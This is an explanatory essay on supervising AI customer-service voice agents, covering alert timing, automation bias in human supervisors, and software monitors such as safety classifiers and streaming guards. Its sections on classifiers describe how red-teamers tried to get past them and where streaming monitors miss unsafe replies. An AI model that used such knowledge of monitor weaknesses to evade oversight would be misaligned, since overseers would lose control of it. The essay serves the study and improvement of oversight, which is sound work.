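Suppose the broadband company replaces its monitor with one that waits until late in the call. The new monitor catches 95% of the serious problems and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other calls, so it raises 69 alerts, of which 19 are real. Precision rises from 3.5% to 28%. But if the supervisor can still change the outcome in only a third of those 19 calls, the new monitor gives her a chance to fix about six problems, compared with 18 under the old one.

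Judged on precision alone, the second monitor would look eight times better. Engineers testing the air traffic system avoided this mistake by counting a warning that came too late as no warning. A call centre could do the same by setting a deadline that leaves a supervisor time to become free, read the alert and act.

These are some of the signals a monitor could use:

| Signal | When it usually appears | What the supervisor can still do |
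|---|---|---|
| A request outside the agent's competence | As soon as the customer makes it | Take over before the agent gives a wrong answer |
| A repeated question | After one or two failed answers | Answer it while the customer is still patient |
| A pending action, such as a refund | Before the action, but often after the agent has promised it | Stop the action and correct the promise |
| Anger | After several failed answers | Solve the problem and try to repair the damage |
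| A demand for a human | Often late, though some customers ask at once | Take over |

The early signals are less certain. A customer may repeat a question because the line is bad, and most refunds are correct. A demand for a human is much clearer, but it hardly needs a monitor's or supervisor's judgement, because the software can put the customer in the queue for a person straight away.

On Taobao, emotional alerts came later than technical ones, and the takeovers that followed them went worse. The advantage of emotional alerts is that software can look for anger in any conversation without knowing the company's policies, but some customers stay calm while things go wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a customer whose refund was too small. Their language model never scored his messages above 2 on a five-point scale of negative feeling, even when he asked where his money was. A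 monitor that looked for anger would probably have missed him, but one that looked for repeated questions might not have, because he had asked about the shortfall three messages earlier.

Google Cloud advertises triggers that let supervisors step in before a customer becomes frustrated. But the test call in its user guide relies on negative sentiment, a sign that the customer is already frustrated.

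The best signal on the billing call is the pending refund, which doesn't depend on how the customer feels. It appears too late to stop the agent from mistakenly saying "thirty days", but before any money moves and usually before the customer hangs up.

### What the alert should contain

A supervisor who takes over a call has to understand the situation before she can improve it. Gaube and colleagues make this situational awareness a condition for a safe handover. She has no time to read the whole transcript, so the alert has to select what matters. For the billing call, it might contain:

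- The reason: the agent quoted a return limit of 30 days, but the limit is 14. The router arrived on day 20.
- The last exchanges: the customer asked about a $120 router charge. The agent told him, "You had thirty days to return it," and offered a refund. He accepted.
- The pending action: a $120 refund, on hold.
- A recommended choice: cancel the refund and correct the agent's statement.

That is about 70 words, which take 17 or 18 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. She could decide in about half that time by reading only the reason and the pending action, then read the rest as she joins the call.

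An alert should give a reason specific enough for the supervisor to check. With only a label like "negative sentiment" or "high risk", she doesn't know what to look for and has to investigate every false alarm from scratch. If the alert shows the agent's words beside the company's actual limit, she can see at once whether they conflict. It should quote the agent exactly, since an AI-written summary could repeat the agent's mistake or introduce a new one.

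Seeing the last exchanges also keeps the supervisor from asking the customer to explain everything again. They should include anything the agent has promised, so that she doesn't contradict it by accident. For the same reason, she needs to know whether an action is pending, finished or irreversible. "Refund $120" could mean any of these.

Recommending a choice saves time, but the recommendation could be wrong. The company might prefer to honour the thirty days as a courtesy, so the alert should offer that option too. It should also show what happens if she does nothing (here, the refund stays on hold), so she can tell whether to interrupt her current customer or finish with him first. A recommendation may also lead her to accept the monitor's view without checking it, which is a good reason to put the evidence first.

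Vendors say more about what their alert features do than about how well they work. Cresta (2025), announcing its product for supervisors, lists negative sentiment, compliance triggers and low confidence as reasons for an alert, and says that each alert comes with key context. An agent can also ask for help, for example when a customer wants a fee waived. Cresta promises that supervisors won't be overwhelmed with alerts, but it reports no test of this, and doesn't say what share of alerts are correct, how many problems the system misses or how long a takeover takes. Google Cloud's overview has no accuracy or outcome figures either, so neither company's description shows whether the features work well.

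### Interrupting, ranking or pausing

A company can handle different alerts in different ways. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds on the same probability when several actions are possible. A call centre could interrupt the supervisor only when the probability is high, and list lower-probability alerts for her to read when she is free.

Suppose the threshold for an interruption is strict enough that the monitor catches half of the 20 serious problems in 10,000 calls and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good calls. Supervisors would get 20 interruptions, ten of them for real problems. The other 497 alerts would go to the list, and only eight of those (1.6%) would be real. Interruptions would be believable, but a busy supervisor would have little reason to open the list.

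American air traffic controllers had a similar arrangement in 2012. Rein and colleagues describe one system that checked two or three minutes ahead for aircraft that would come too close and flashed their labels on the main radar display. Another checked up to twenty minutes ahead and showed red or yellow numbers on a second display. Controllers generally thought the long-range system gave too many false alarms, which made moving it to the main display risky. But a controller working alone under pressure would probably rarely or never look at the second display. A quiet list similarly spares a supervisor interruptions, but she may not read it when she most needs to.

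Showing supervisors how confident the monitor is may not help much by itself. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment where an aid gave people a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was fairly good, but people used it poorly, and worked with it much less efficiently than pairs of people work with each other. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* leaves the benefit of alerts graded by likelihood to further research. Graded alerts are a sensible way to limit interruptions, but a company can't assume that a supervisor will weigh "70% likely" correctly.

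A ranked list lets the supervisor start at the top and stop when she runs out of time. The ranking should reflect how much is at stake and whether she can still act, as well as the probability of an error. A $120 refund with a 30% chance of being wrong represents an average loss of $36, while a $20 credit with a 90% chance of being wrong represents $18, so the refund should come first. An angry customer should rank below both if the supervisor can no longer help him, and above both if she still can and he is about to cancel a contract. The software therefore has to update the list as calls progress, and move an alert to a queue for later review once it is too late to act.

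An alert about a refund helps only if the supervisor reacts before the payment goes out. If the software also pauses the refund when it sends the alert, she can finish with another customer before responding.

The delay mainly affects customers whose refunds were correct. In the example with 499 false alarms, holding each customer's refund for two minutes would add up to about 17 hours of waiting, but an average of only six seconds for each of the 10,000 calls. Most of those customers might not notice if the agent kept talking to them. Pausing the conversation would be far more disruptive, since 499 people would listen to silence or hold music for no reason.

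Alibaba's monitors passed the whole chat to a worker after an alert, so the Taobao experiment can't show whether it would have been better to hold only the refund. A company could find out by randomly assigning alerts to one approach or the other and comparing how many wrong payments went out, how long customers waited and how many customers came back.

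## Do supervisors notice errors, or come to trust the system?

Supervisors will probably miss many of the errors that don't trigger an alert. They tend to assume that all is well when they see no alert, and their attention fades during long periods of watching whether or not they trust the software. Both problems affect some people more than others, and companies can reduce both. But several of the usual remedies require the supervisor to stop and check something, which she can do when a refund is on hold but rarely when the agent is already speaking the sentence she needs to check.

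### Three ways to miss the same mistake

The supervisor on the billing call could let the mistake through in any of these ways:

- She follows bad advice. An alert recommends approving the $120 refund, and she approves it without looking at the dates. Psychologists call this an error of commission.
- She relies on silence. The monitor raises no alert, so she assumes the call is fine and reads another one. This is an error of omission.
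- Her attention fades. Three hours into her shift, she has the right transcript open and looks straight at "thirty days" without taking it in. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it happens even when there is no automation to trust.

Errors of commission and omission are both forms of automation bias. A live supervisor is mainly at risk of omission errors and fading attention, because the agent is talking to the customer and nobody asks her to decide anything for most of the shift. She can make an error of commission only when software gives her a recommendation. The rest of the time, she has to notice problems unprompted.

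Most of the recent experiments study people who receive an AI's advice and then make a decision. These experiments are good evidence about a supervisor who approves refunds, but weaker evidence about one who watches calls.

### What the early experiments found

In the classic research on attention, people watched for signals without any automation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his test, in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in small, regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

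People who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered fully. In another version, a telephone message after an hour encouraged participants to try harder, which also revived their performance for a while.

Supervising calls is much less monotonous than watching Mackworth's pointer, and each takeover interrupts the watching. But the pointer made a double jump every two or three minutes on average, whereas a supervisor with twelve calls at a time will see a serious problem only about once every five and a half hours if 0.2% of calls go seriously wrong. Researchers don't seem to have measured how a call supervisor's attention changes over a shift, so it is hard to say which difference matters more.

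Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested what happens when people have an automated monitor to rely on. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had only the instruments, which were always right. The other half also had a computer that watched the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect.

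The students who used the computer responded to only 59% of the problems it failed to mention, compared with 97% for the students without it. They followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although the instruments in front of them contradicted those recommendations.

A related NASA study, *Automation*, compared people's responses to the same events with and without an aid. It attributed the omission errors to the aid's presence, not to a general tendency towards complacency. But people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. So whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much people would notice without it.

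Even without a monitor, a supervisor with twelve calls has only about a one in nineteen chance, or 5%, of listening at the moment the agent says "thirty days". If a monitor made her less attentive in the same proportion as the students (59 to 97), that chance would fall to about 3%. A monitor that caught one such error in ten would more than make up for the loss. The loss would be far greater for someone who follows a single conversation, as the physicians did in the AMIE clinic study. Automation bias is therefore a stronger argument against adding a monitor when a supervisor follows one conversation than when she has many calls.

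*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to check an automated system often enough. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This fits a supervisor who is busy with one customer while the agent talks to eleven others.

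In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts as well as beginners became complacent, and that simple practice didn't cure it. They also concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Telling supervisors to stay alert, or having two of them watch the same screen, is therefore unlikely to help much.

### Why a reliable agent is harder to supervise

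In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder for people. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, then leave the operator to watch the machine and deal with whatever goes wrong. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't use. When the operator has to take over, the situation is likely to be unusual, so she needs more skill than before despite having had less practice.

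In a lecture on automation, NASA similarly says that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Reliability can also encourage misplaced trust. A review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Call supervisors get more practice than Bainbridge's operators, at least for now. If 5% of calls need a person, a supervisor who oversees 720 calls in a shift would take over about 36. If a better agent reduced that share to 0.5%, she would take over three or four, and they would probably be harder. She could stay good at calming angry customers but forget an ordinary rule, such as the fourteen-day limit, because she never has to quote it. She would need that rule to notice the mistake on the billing call.

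Supervisors who also served some customers themselves, as Alibaba's workers did, would stay in practice but have less attention for supervising. A company might do better to schedule separate hours for handling calls and for supervising the AI.

### Following an AI's advice

The recent experiments are closer to approving a held refund than to watching a call. The largest is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites. It showed 2,784 people tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from the table, and asked them whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves so that they could control the errors.

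Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each table.

| Error in the AI's figure | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| A spelling error, such as confused digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The participants could see the source throughout, and more than half of the scored answers were wrong, so they had good reason to be suspicious. They still missed about a fifth of the simple errors. A supervisor would see wrong answers far less often, so she would have less reason to be suspicious. If the system wrongly says "thirty days," that is a simple error when the actual limit is on the screen beside it. Otherwise, she has to know the rule to catch it.

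Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections, so they missed more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra step and 66% without it). If a supervisor can approve a refund with one click but has to write a reason to reject it, she will probably approve more refunds she should have rejected. The company can avoid this by making both choices equally easy.

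About half the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier. People who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors, even after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

A live supervisor has less time than this, and the evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The participants judged twenty images unaided, then the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

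| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 percentage points | 15.3 percentage points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |
| Judgments that went from right to wrong after wrong AI advice | 7% | 7% |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 percentage points | 27.8 percentage points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted fully) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

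People relied on the AI more with the countdown. They didn't follow wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger when they did. Only 19 judgments in each condition went from right to wrong, so the difference in error size could easily be due to chance. No group repeated the task without advice, so some of those judgments might have changed anyway.

The AI's effect on accuracy was mixed too. It reduced the average error, if anything more so under time pressure. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether people correctly placed each image above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. On that measure, people followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times.

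Missing advice can mislead people too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients struggling to breathe. An AI estimated the likelihood of three possible causes, each with its own treatment. One group saw all the estimates, including the wrong ones. The other group saw, in place of the wrong estimates, a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

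In cases the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its estimates. Hiding the estimates raised accuracy only to 55%. Clinicians failed to give 31% of the necessary treatments when they worked alone, 41% when they saw the wrong estimates, and 42% when the estimates were hidden. Before they started, clinicians in the group with hidden estimates had to confirm they understood that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition when it showed no estimate, but many still seem to have assumed that it had not.

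This experiment was about advice, but it also bears on omission errors. A call supervisor has a better reason to find silence reassuring, because a monitor stays silent when it finds nothing wrong. The card for the billing call could show "return limits not checked", so that she would at least know what the monitor hadn't checked. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that such a notice wouldn't work on everyone.

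### Who is less susceptible

Some people follow wrong advice much less than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

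When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjustment for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI. (Kahn and colleagues' main figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those where the AI was right.) Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, so the cadets weren't simply more stubborn. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to the civilians.

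Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that, because the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and did much better in the practice rounds. The design also couldn't measure omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

Experience seems to help in medicine too. More experienced pathology staff relied less on the AI's estimates. The AI's silence raised the rate of missed treatments by only two percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 among the rest. But the clinicians who had used such software were also older and more likely to be physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

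Motivation may matter as much as expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine that found bias used online workers who had no stake in the answer and were paid to finish quickly. The evidence for bias was much weaker where experts did realistic versions of their own tasks.

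These findings don't contradict Parasuraman and Manzey, because experts can be less biased without being immune. A paid supervisor who knows the return policy would probably do better than a volunteer in a laboratory. But in nearly all of this evidence, the experimenter asked people for a decision, so it doesn't show that experts are better at noticing a problem on a call that nobody has asked them about.

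### Watching an agent work

Two recent studies come closer to live supervision, though neither involves conversation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people supervise an AI that uses websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched a recording of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing another eight. They could pause the recording, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

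Supervision often led to better results. People avoided the pre-ticked box 33% of the time when they worked alone and 80% when they supervised. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and worse results in two. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition. Some of the improvement may have come from Operator, which the researchers chose because it had resisted manipulation best in an earlier test.

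The supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it. They stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected, and one participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

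Stopping when something looks odd is a quick, sensible strategy for a call supervisor too. It wouldn't help on the billing call, where the agent politely answers the question and offers a refund, as it does on hundreds of other calls. The supervisors on the website tasks had an easier job, with one agent to watch and a pause button, yet eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing some of the actions. A supervisor with twelve live calls and no pause button would presumably miss more.

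People who can choose how to supervise an AI may not watch it work at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about the AI agents that write code for them. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time, and most never actively looked at its reasoning. They set limits and agreed on a plan beforehand, divided the work into small tasks, and reviewed the finished code. If an agent took unusually long, they might suspect it had gone wrong. Correcting an agent partway through a task was unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent and start again.

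Twelve of the 17 users worked for the same company, so their habits may not be typical. But they were experienced and knew that agents make mistakes. Their choice made sense because code can usually wait for a review before anyone runs it. A company can also hold a refund for review, but it can't do that with a spoken answer.

Developers who reviewed an agent's finished code told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. This shows how doing less of the work can make it harder to check, though it doesn't prove that the developers had lost any skill.

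### Remedies that need time

One way to reduce errors of commission is to have the supervisor decide before she sees the AI's answer. For a held refund, the screen could show that the contract ended twenty days before the router arrived, and she would enter whether the customer qualifies. The screen would show that the agent had said yes only after she answered. This might take her twenty or thirty seconds, during which the agent could ask the customer other questions.

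In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, everyone decided before getting the advice, and wrong advice still changed some people's minds. The experiment doesn't show how much deciding first helped, because no one got the advice first. A supervisor can't use this method for the agent's speech, because they hear the answer at the same moment as the customer.

Explanations also take time to read, and they don't reliably help. The pathology staff could see the cells the AI had detected and examples illustrating its reasoning, but wrong estimates still swayed them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the AI's answer themselves, and that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. A supervisor reviewing a held refund can check the two dates against the limit in a few seconds, while a paragraph about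 why the refund seems justified takes longer to read and might persuade her that it is.

Holding supervisors accountable might reduce errors without taking time during a call. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability with pilots in simulated flights where automation-related errors were possible. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

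This doesn't prove that feeling responsible made them careful, since careful people may simply feel more responsible. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, although it was only £0.75. If accountability works by making people double-check, a supervisor also needs time to do it, and with twelve calls she has only about 25 seconds for each.

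### Remedies that cost no time on the call

Shorter periods of watching address fading attention directly. Mackworth's results suggest changing tasks after about half an hour, though the right interval for calls could be quite different. The company needn't pay people to rest, because a supervisor could watch for half an hour and then serve customers for the next half-hour, which would also keep her knowledge of the policies fresh. But whoever takes over the screen each time has to catch up on twelve calls in progress. Rest also wouldn't necessarily stop a supervisor from trusting a silent monitor.

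Planted test errors could help with that. The software would occasionally add a simulated call, in which the agent makes a known mistake, to the supervisor's screen and tell her right afterwards whether she caught it. Airport security already uses a similar system, which inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. No real customer has to hear a wrong answer, and two eight-minute test calls per shift would make up only about 0.3% of the conversation time on her screen.

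The evidence that such tests keep people alert is limited. In a laboratory simulation of an industrial process, people who had experienced rare failures of an automated aid during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards. But in the emissions experiment, participants whose first three AI answers were all wrong did no better on the next seven than those whose first three were all correct. The first group apparently had to discover the early errors themselves, whereas a supervisor would get immediate feedback. She might also learn to recognise the test calls, or get better at spotting only the kinds of error the company plants.

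Even if the tests didn't make supervisors more attentive, they would measure what supervisors catch. Asking supervisors what they noticed isn't a good substitute, since the pilots in the accountability experiment sometimes remembered seeing signals that hadn't been there. If ten supervisors each had two test calls per shift, the company would have 100 results within five working days, enough to estimate the share of planted errors they catch to within about ten percentage points. The company could then repeat the test with each supervisor overseeing six calls instead of twelve, or with the monitor switched off for the simulated calls, to see how much difference each change makes.

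## Can software do the watching instead?

Software can check every sentence of every call, which no supervisor can do. A fixed rule can block a wrong refund before any money moves, but software is less dependable at stopping a wrong sentence. The best published results come from monitors that look for dangerous content in written text. Nobody seems to have published how often a monitor on live phone calls catches an ordinary mistake like "thirty days".

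People still make decisions under this arrangement, but before the call. They write rules about what the agent may say and do, and set the confidence level at which the monitor acts. The monitor then applies the rules in a fraction of a second, on every call at once.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic built to stop people from tricking its model Claude into helping with chemical weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules that allow explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and the researchers used them to train classifiers, programs that sort text into categories (here, harmful and harmless). If the harm score for a reply passes a threshold, the system cuts the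 reply off.

### Where the check can sit

| What the software checks | Extra wait for the customer | What the customer hears before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's words, before the agent replies | The length of the check, or less if it runs while he talks | Nothing |
| The reply, as the model generates it | Almost none, unless the system holds speech back | Nothing if the text is ready early, otherwise a few words to a sentence |
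| The transcript, using a second model in parallel | None | At least one whole reply |
| The action, using a fixed rule | Almost none | Perhaps a promise of a refund, but no refund follows |

A check on the customer's words can stop the agent from answering a dangerous request at all, but it lengthens the pause if the agent has to wait for the result. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a monitor for audio that takes about 1.4 seconds per clip. Adding that to a pause of 0.4 seconds would make the wait more than four times as long. On the billing call, the check would find nothing, because the customer asks an ordinary question and the mistake is in the answer.

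A monitor that scores the reply could catch the mistake, but how much the customer hears first depends on whether the model writes faster than it speaks. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper about a display for voice conversations, reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 delivers the text of a reply before the audio, and estimates that the voice speaks 15 characters a second. At that speed, a customer who hears "You had thirty days to return it, so I can refund the full $120 today" reaches the end of "thirty days" after about 1.3 seconds. If the monitor had the whole sentence when the audio started, it would have that long to stop the agent without making the customer wait longer than usual.

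A full-duplex model may leave no such margin. Thinking Machines' model produces its speech 200 milliseconds at a time, so a monitor could score "thirty days" only about when the customer hears it. The company could hold the speech back until the monitor has checked it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with text, releasing each sentence only after checking it, while the model writes the next one. The reader hardly notices the delay because the model writes quickly. But the sentence about the refund takes nearly five seconds to say, and if a model generates speech at speaking speed, the customer would wait that long before hearing a word.

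The third design lets the agent talk and has a second model read along. This model can be larger and slower, since nobody is waiting for it. Kang and colleagues used two general-purpose audio models as judges, and the models took 2.5 and 3.2 seconds per clip, long enough for an agent to say six to eight words. The second model also needs a transcript. If it reads the provisional one that Uberti and Malkani describe, it may react to words that the transcription software misheard or attributed to the wrong speaker.

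The correction therefore usually comes a turn late: "Sorry, I gave you the wrong limit. It's fourteen days." That is fine for the billing call, because the customer is still on the line and has had no time to act on the mistake. A late correction would not help if the agent had read out somebody else's address.

Replicant's *Balancing the tradeoffs of supervisor LLMs in real-time conversations* describes a commercial version. Replicant, which sells AI agents for call centres, runs several fast models during the call, each looking for a narrow kind of problem, because a single model checking for every error would be slower. At important moments, such as when checking the caller's identity, the agent may ask the caller to hold while a slower model works. It may ask again just before the goodbye, while the software reviews the whole call for claims the agent made up. That last check looks like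 software's best chance to correct "thirty days" on the billing call, provided it has the right limit to check against. Replicant gives no figures for how many errors these checks catch or how long callers hold.

Fixed rules on actions are the simplest design and probably the best one for refunds. OpenAI lets developers have GPT-Live-1 pass its tool calls to a separate text model, and a company can put its own software between that model and the payment system. A cap of $150 would let the $120 refund through. A better rule would compare the contract's end date with the router's arrival date and reject the refund if they are more than fourteen days apart. This check needs no AI, takes almost no time, and works even if the agent has the wrong limit. The agent would then have to tell the customer that the refund isn't coming after all, which is awkward but costs the company less than paying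 it.

The rule has to run before each payment. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which uses an AI model to judge whether an agent has behaved safely, checks only once, just before the agent's final reply, because checking after every tool call would add up to a noticeable delay. By then the agent may already have sent the money. A fixed rule that compares two dates can run before every payment without a noticeable delay.

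### How well the monitors perform

These results come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| System | What it caught | False alarms | Cost or delay | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Over 95% of attacks | 0.38 percentage points more refusals on real traffic | 23.7% more computing | Text |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | All but one serious attack strategy in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of real requests refused | About a fortieth of the computing of an earlier version | Text |
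| Qwen3Guard-Stream | First flag in the right sentence in 86% of cases | 4% to 15% of safe replies, in an outside test | Can act after two tokens | Text |
| SentGuard | 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences | 7.4% of safe replies | Holds back one sentence | Text |
| AudioGuard | 87% of clips classified correctly | Not separate from accuracy | 1.4 seconds per clip | Audio clips |

Without classifiers, Claude refused only 14% of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues tried, compared with over 95% with them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs much less computation because it checks in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a small formula applied to numbers Claude already computes as it writes. In an example with Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), while even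 a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a larger classifier.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system. They found one strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, and none that worked for all eight. That is impressive because the attackers were trying hard to fool the monitor, unlike an agent that misquotes a return policy by mistake.

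But stopping a reply late does more harm in speech than in writing. When Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on saved attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may underestimate how many succeeded. If the flag comes near the end of a reply on the phone, the customer has already heard nearly all of it. During training, they also averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, which is about twelve words or nearly five seconds of speech, so that one odd word wouldn't stop a reply. In use, the system keeps a running average that can react sooner, but a mistake as short as "thirty days" might barely move it.

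*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes closest to measuring how soon a monitor reacts. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial, and raises a flag when two tokens in a row are not labelled safe. People marked the sentence in which each of 813 replies first became unsafe or controversial, and in nearly 86% of cases the first flag fell in that sentence. The streaming version scores only about two points out of 100 lower than a version that reads the whole reply first on F1, which combines missed problems and false alarms.

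Yu and colleagues got worse results when they tested its largest version against their own system. That version caught 77% of unsafe replies within two sentences on one set of examples and 53% on another. Some replies may have turned unsafe only after the second sentence, and the researchers have a rival product to promote, but the gap between the two sets also reflects the difficulty of judging a sentence without knowing how it ends. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this difficulty makes streaming monitors both block harmless replies on sensitive subjects and miss some successful attacks.

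Even small error rates add up over a call. If a monitor wrongly stops 0.05% of replies, and errors are independent, it will interrupt about 1% of twenty-reply calls. At SentGuard's rate of 7.4%, it would interrupt nearly four in five. Conversations about routers should cause far fewer false alarms than the sensitive questions in safety tests, so a company that wants to use such a monitor would need to measure the rate on its own calls.

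It would also have to teach the monitor its own rules, since all five systems look for things like weapons advice, abuse and self-harm, and none would flag "thirty days". Sharma and colleagues' method could in principle produce a classifier for wrong statements about returns, but a program that compares the stated number with the policy might do just as well. Neither seems to have a published test on live calls.

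### Safety checks in ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes monitors that check what the user and the model say during the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the model towards a better answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation. OpenAI also offers crisis helplines during conversations about self-harm, and may notify parents with linked accounts if a teenager shows signs of suicidal intent.

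Having several responses makes sense because false alarms are inevitable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a monitor caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged just 0.05% of other messages, about 85% of its alerts would be false. Showing an unneeded helpline number does little harm, but hanging up on someone who is upset could do a lot.

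The system card also reports how GPT-Live compares with Advanced Voice Mode, the older version. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, real users' prompts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Mental health, synthetic prompts | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Self-harm, real users' prompts | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
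| Self-harm, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The gains on self-harm appear in both tests. On mental health, the main model improved a lot on synthetic prompts but not at all on real ones. OpenAI built the real-prompt test around cases in which the older models had not given ideal answers. This favours the new models, because a test made of one model's failures will usually make another model look better. OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how safe the models are in ordinary use, because it chose the prompts to be difficult.

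OpenAI produced these numbers by giving each model a prompt and judging whether its reply was safe, so they don't measure how well the monitors work. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a news summary of the launch, wrongly reports that GPT-Live-1 "flagged" 84% of mental-health queries. The 0.84 describes how well the model answered them. OpenAI's testers also attacked the models with the system-level protections switched off. This is a good way to find weaknesses in a model, but it doesn't show how often the live checks catch an unsafe reply, how quickly they act or how many harmless conversations they interrupt.

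### What a monitor can miss

A transcript contains the words of a call but not the voice. "I'm fine, thanks" reads the same whether the customer is cheerful or crying. Kang and colleagues tried to address this with two parallel checks. One scans the audio for sounds such as a child's voice, a scream or a gunshot, and the other transcribes the speech and evaluates the words. Rules then combine the results, so that sexual language can count as more serious when the speaker sounds like a child.

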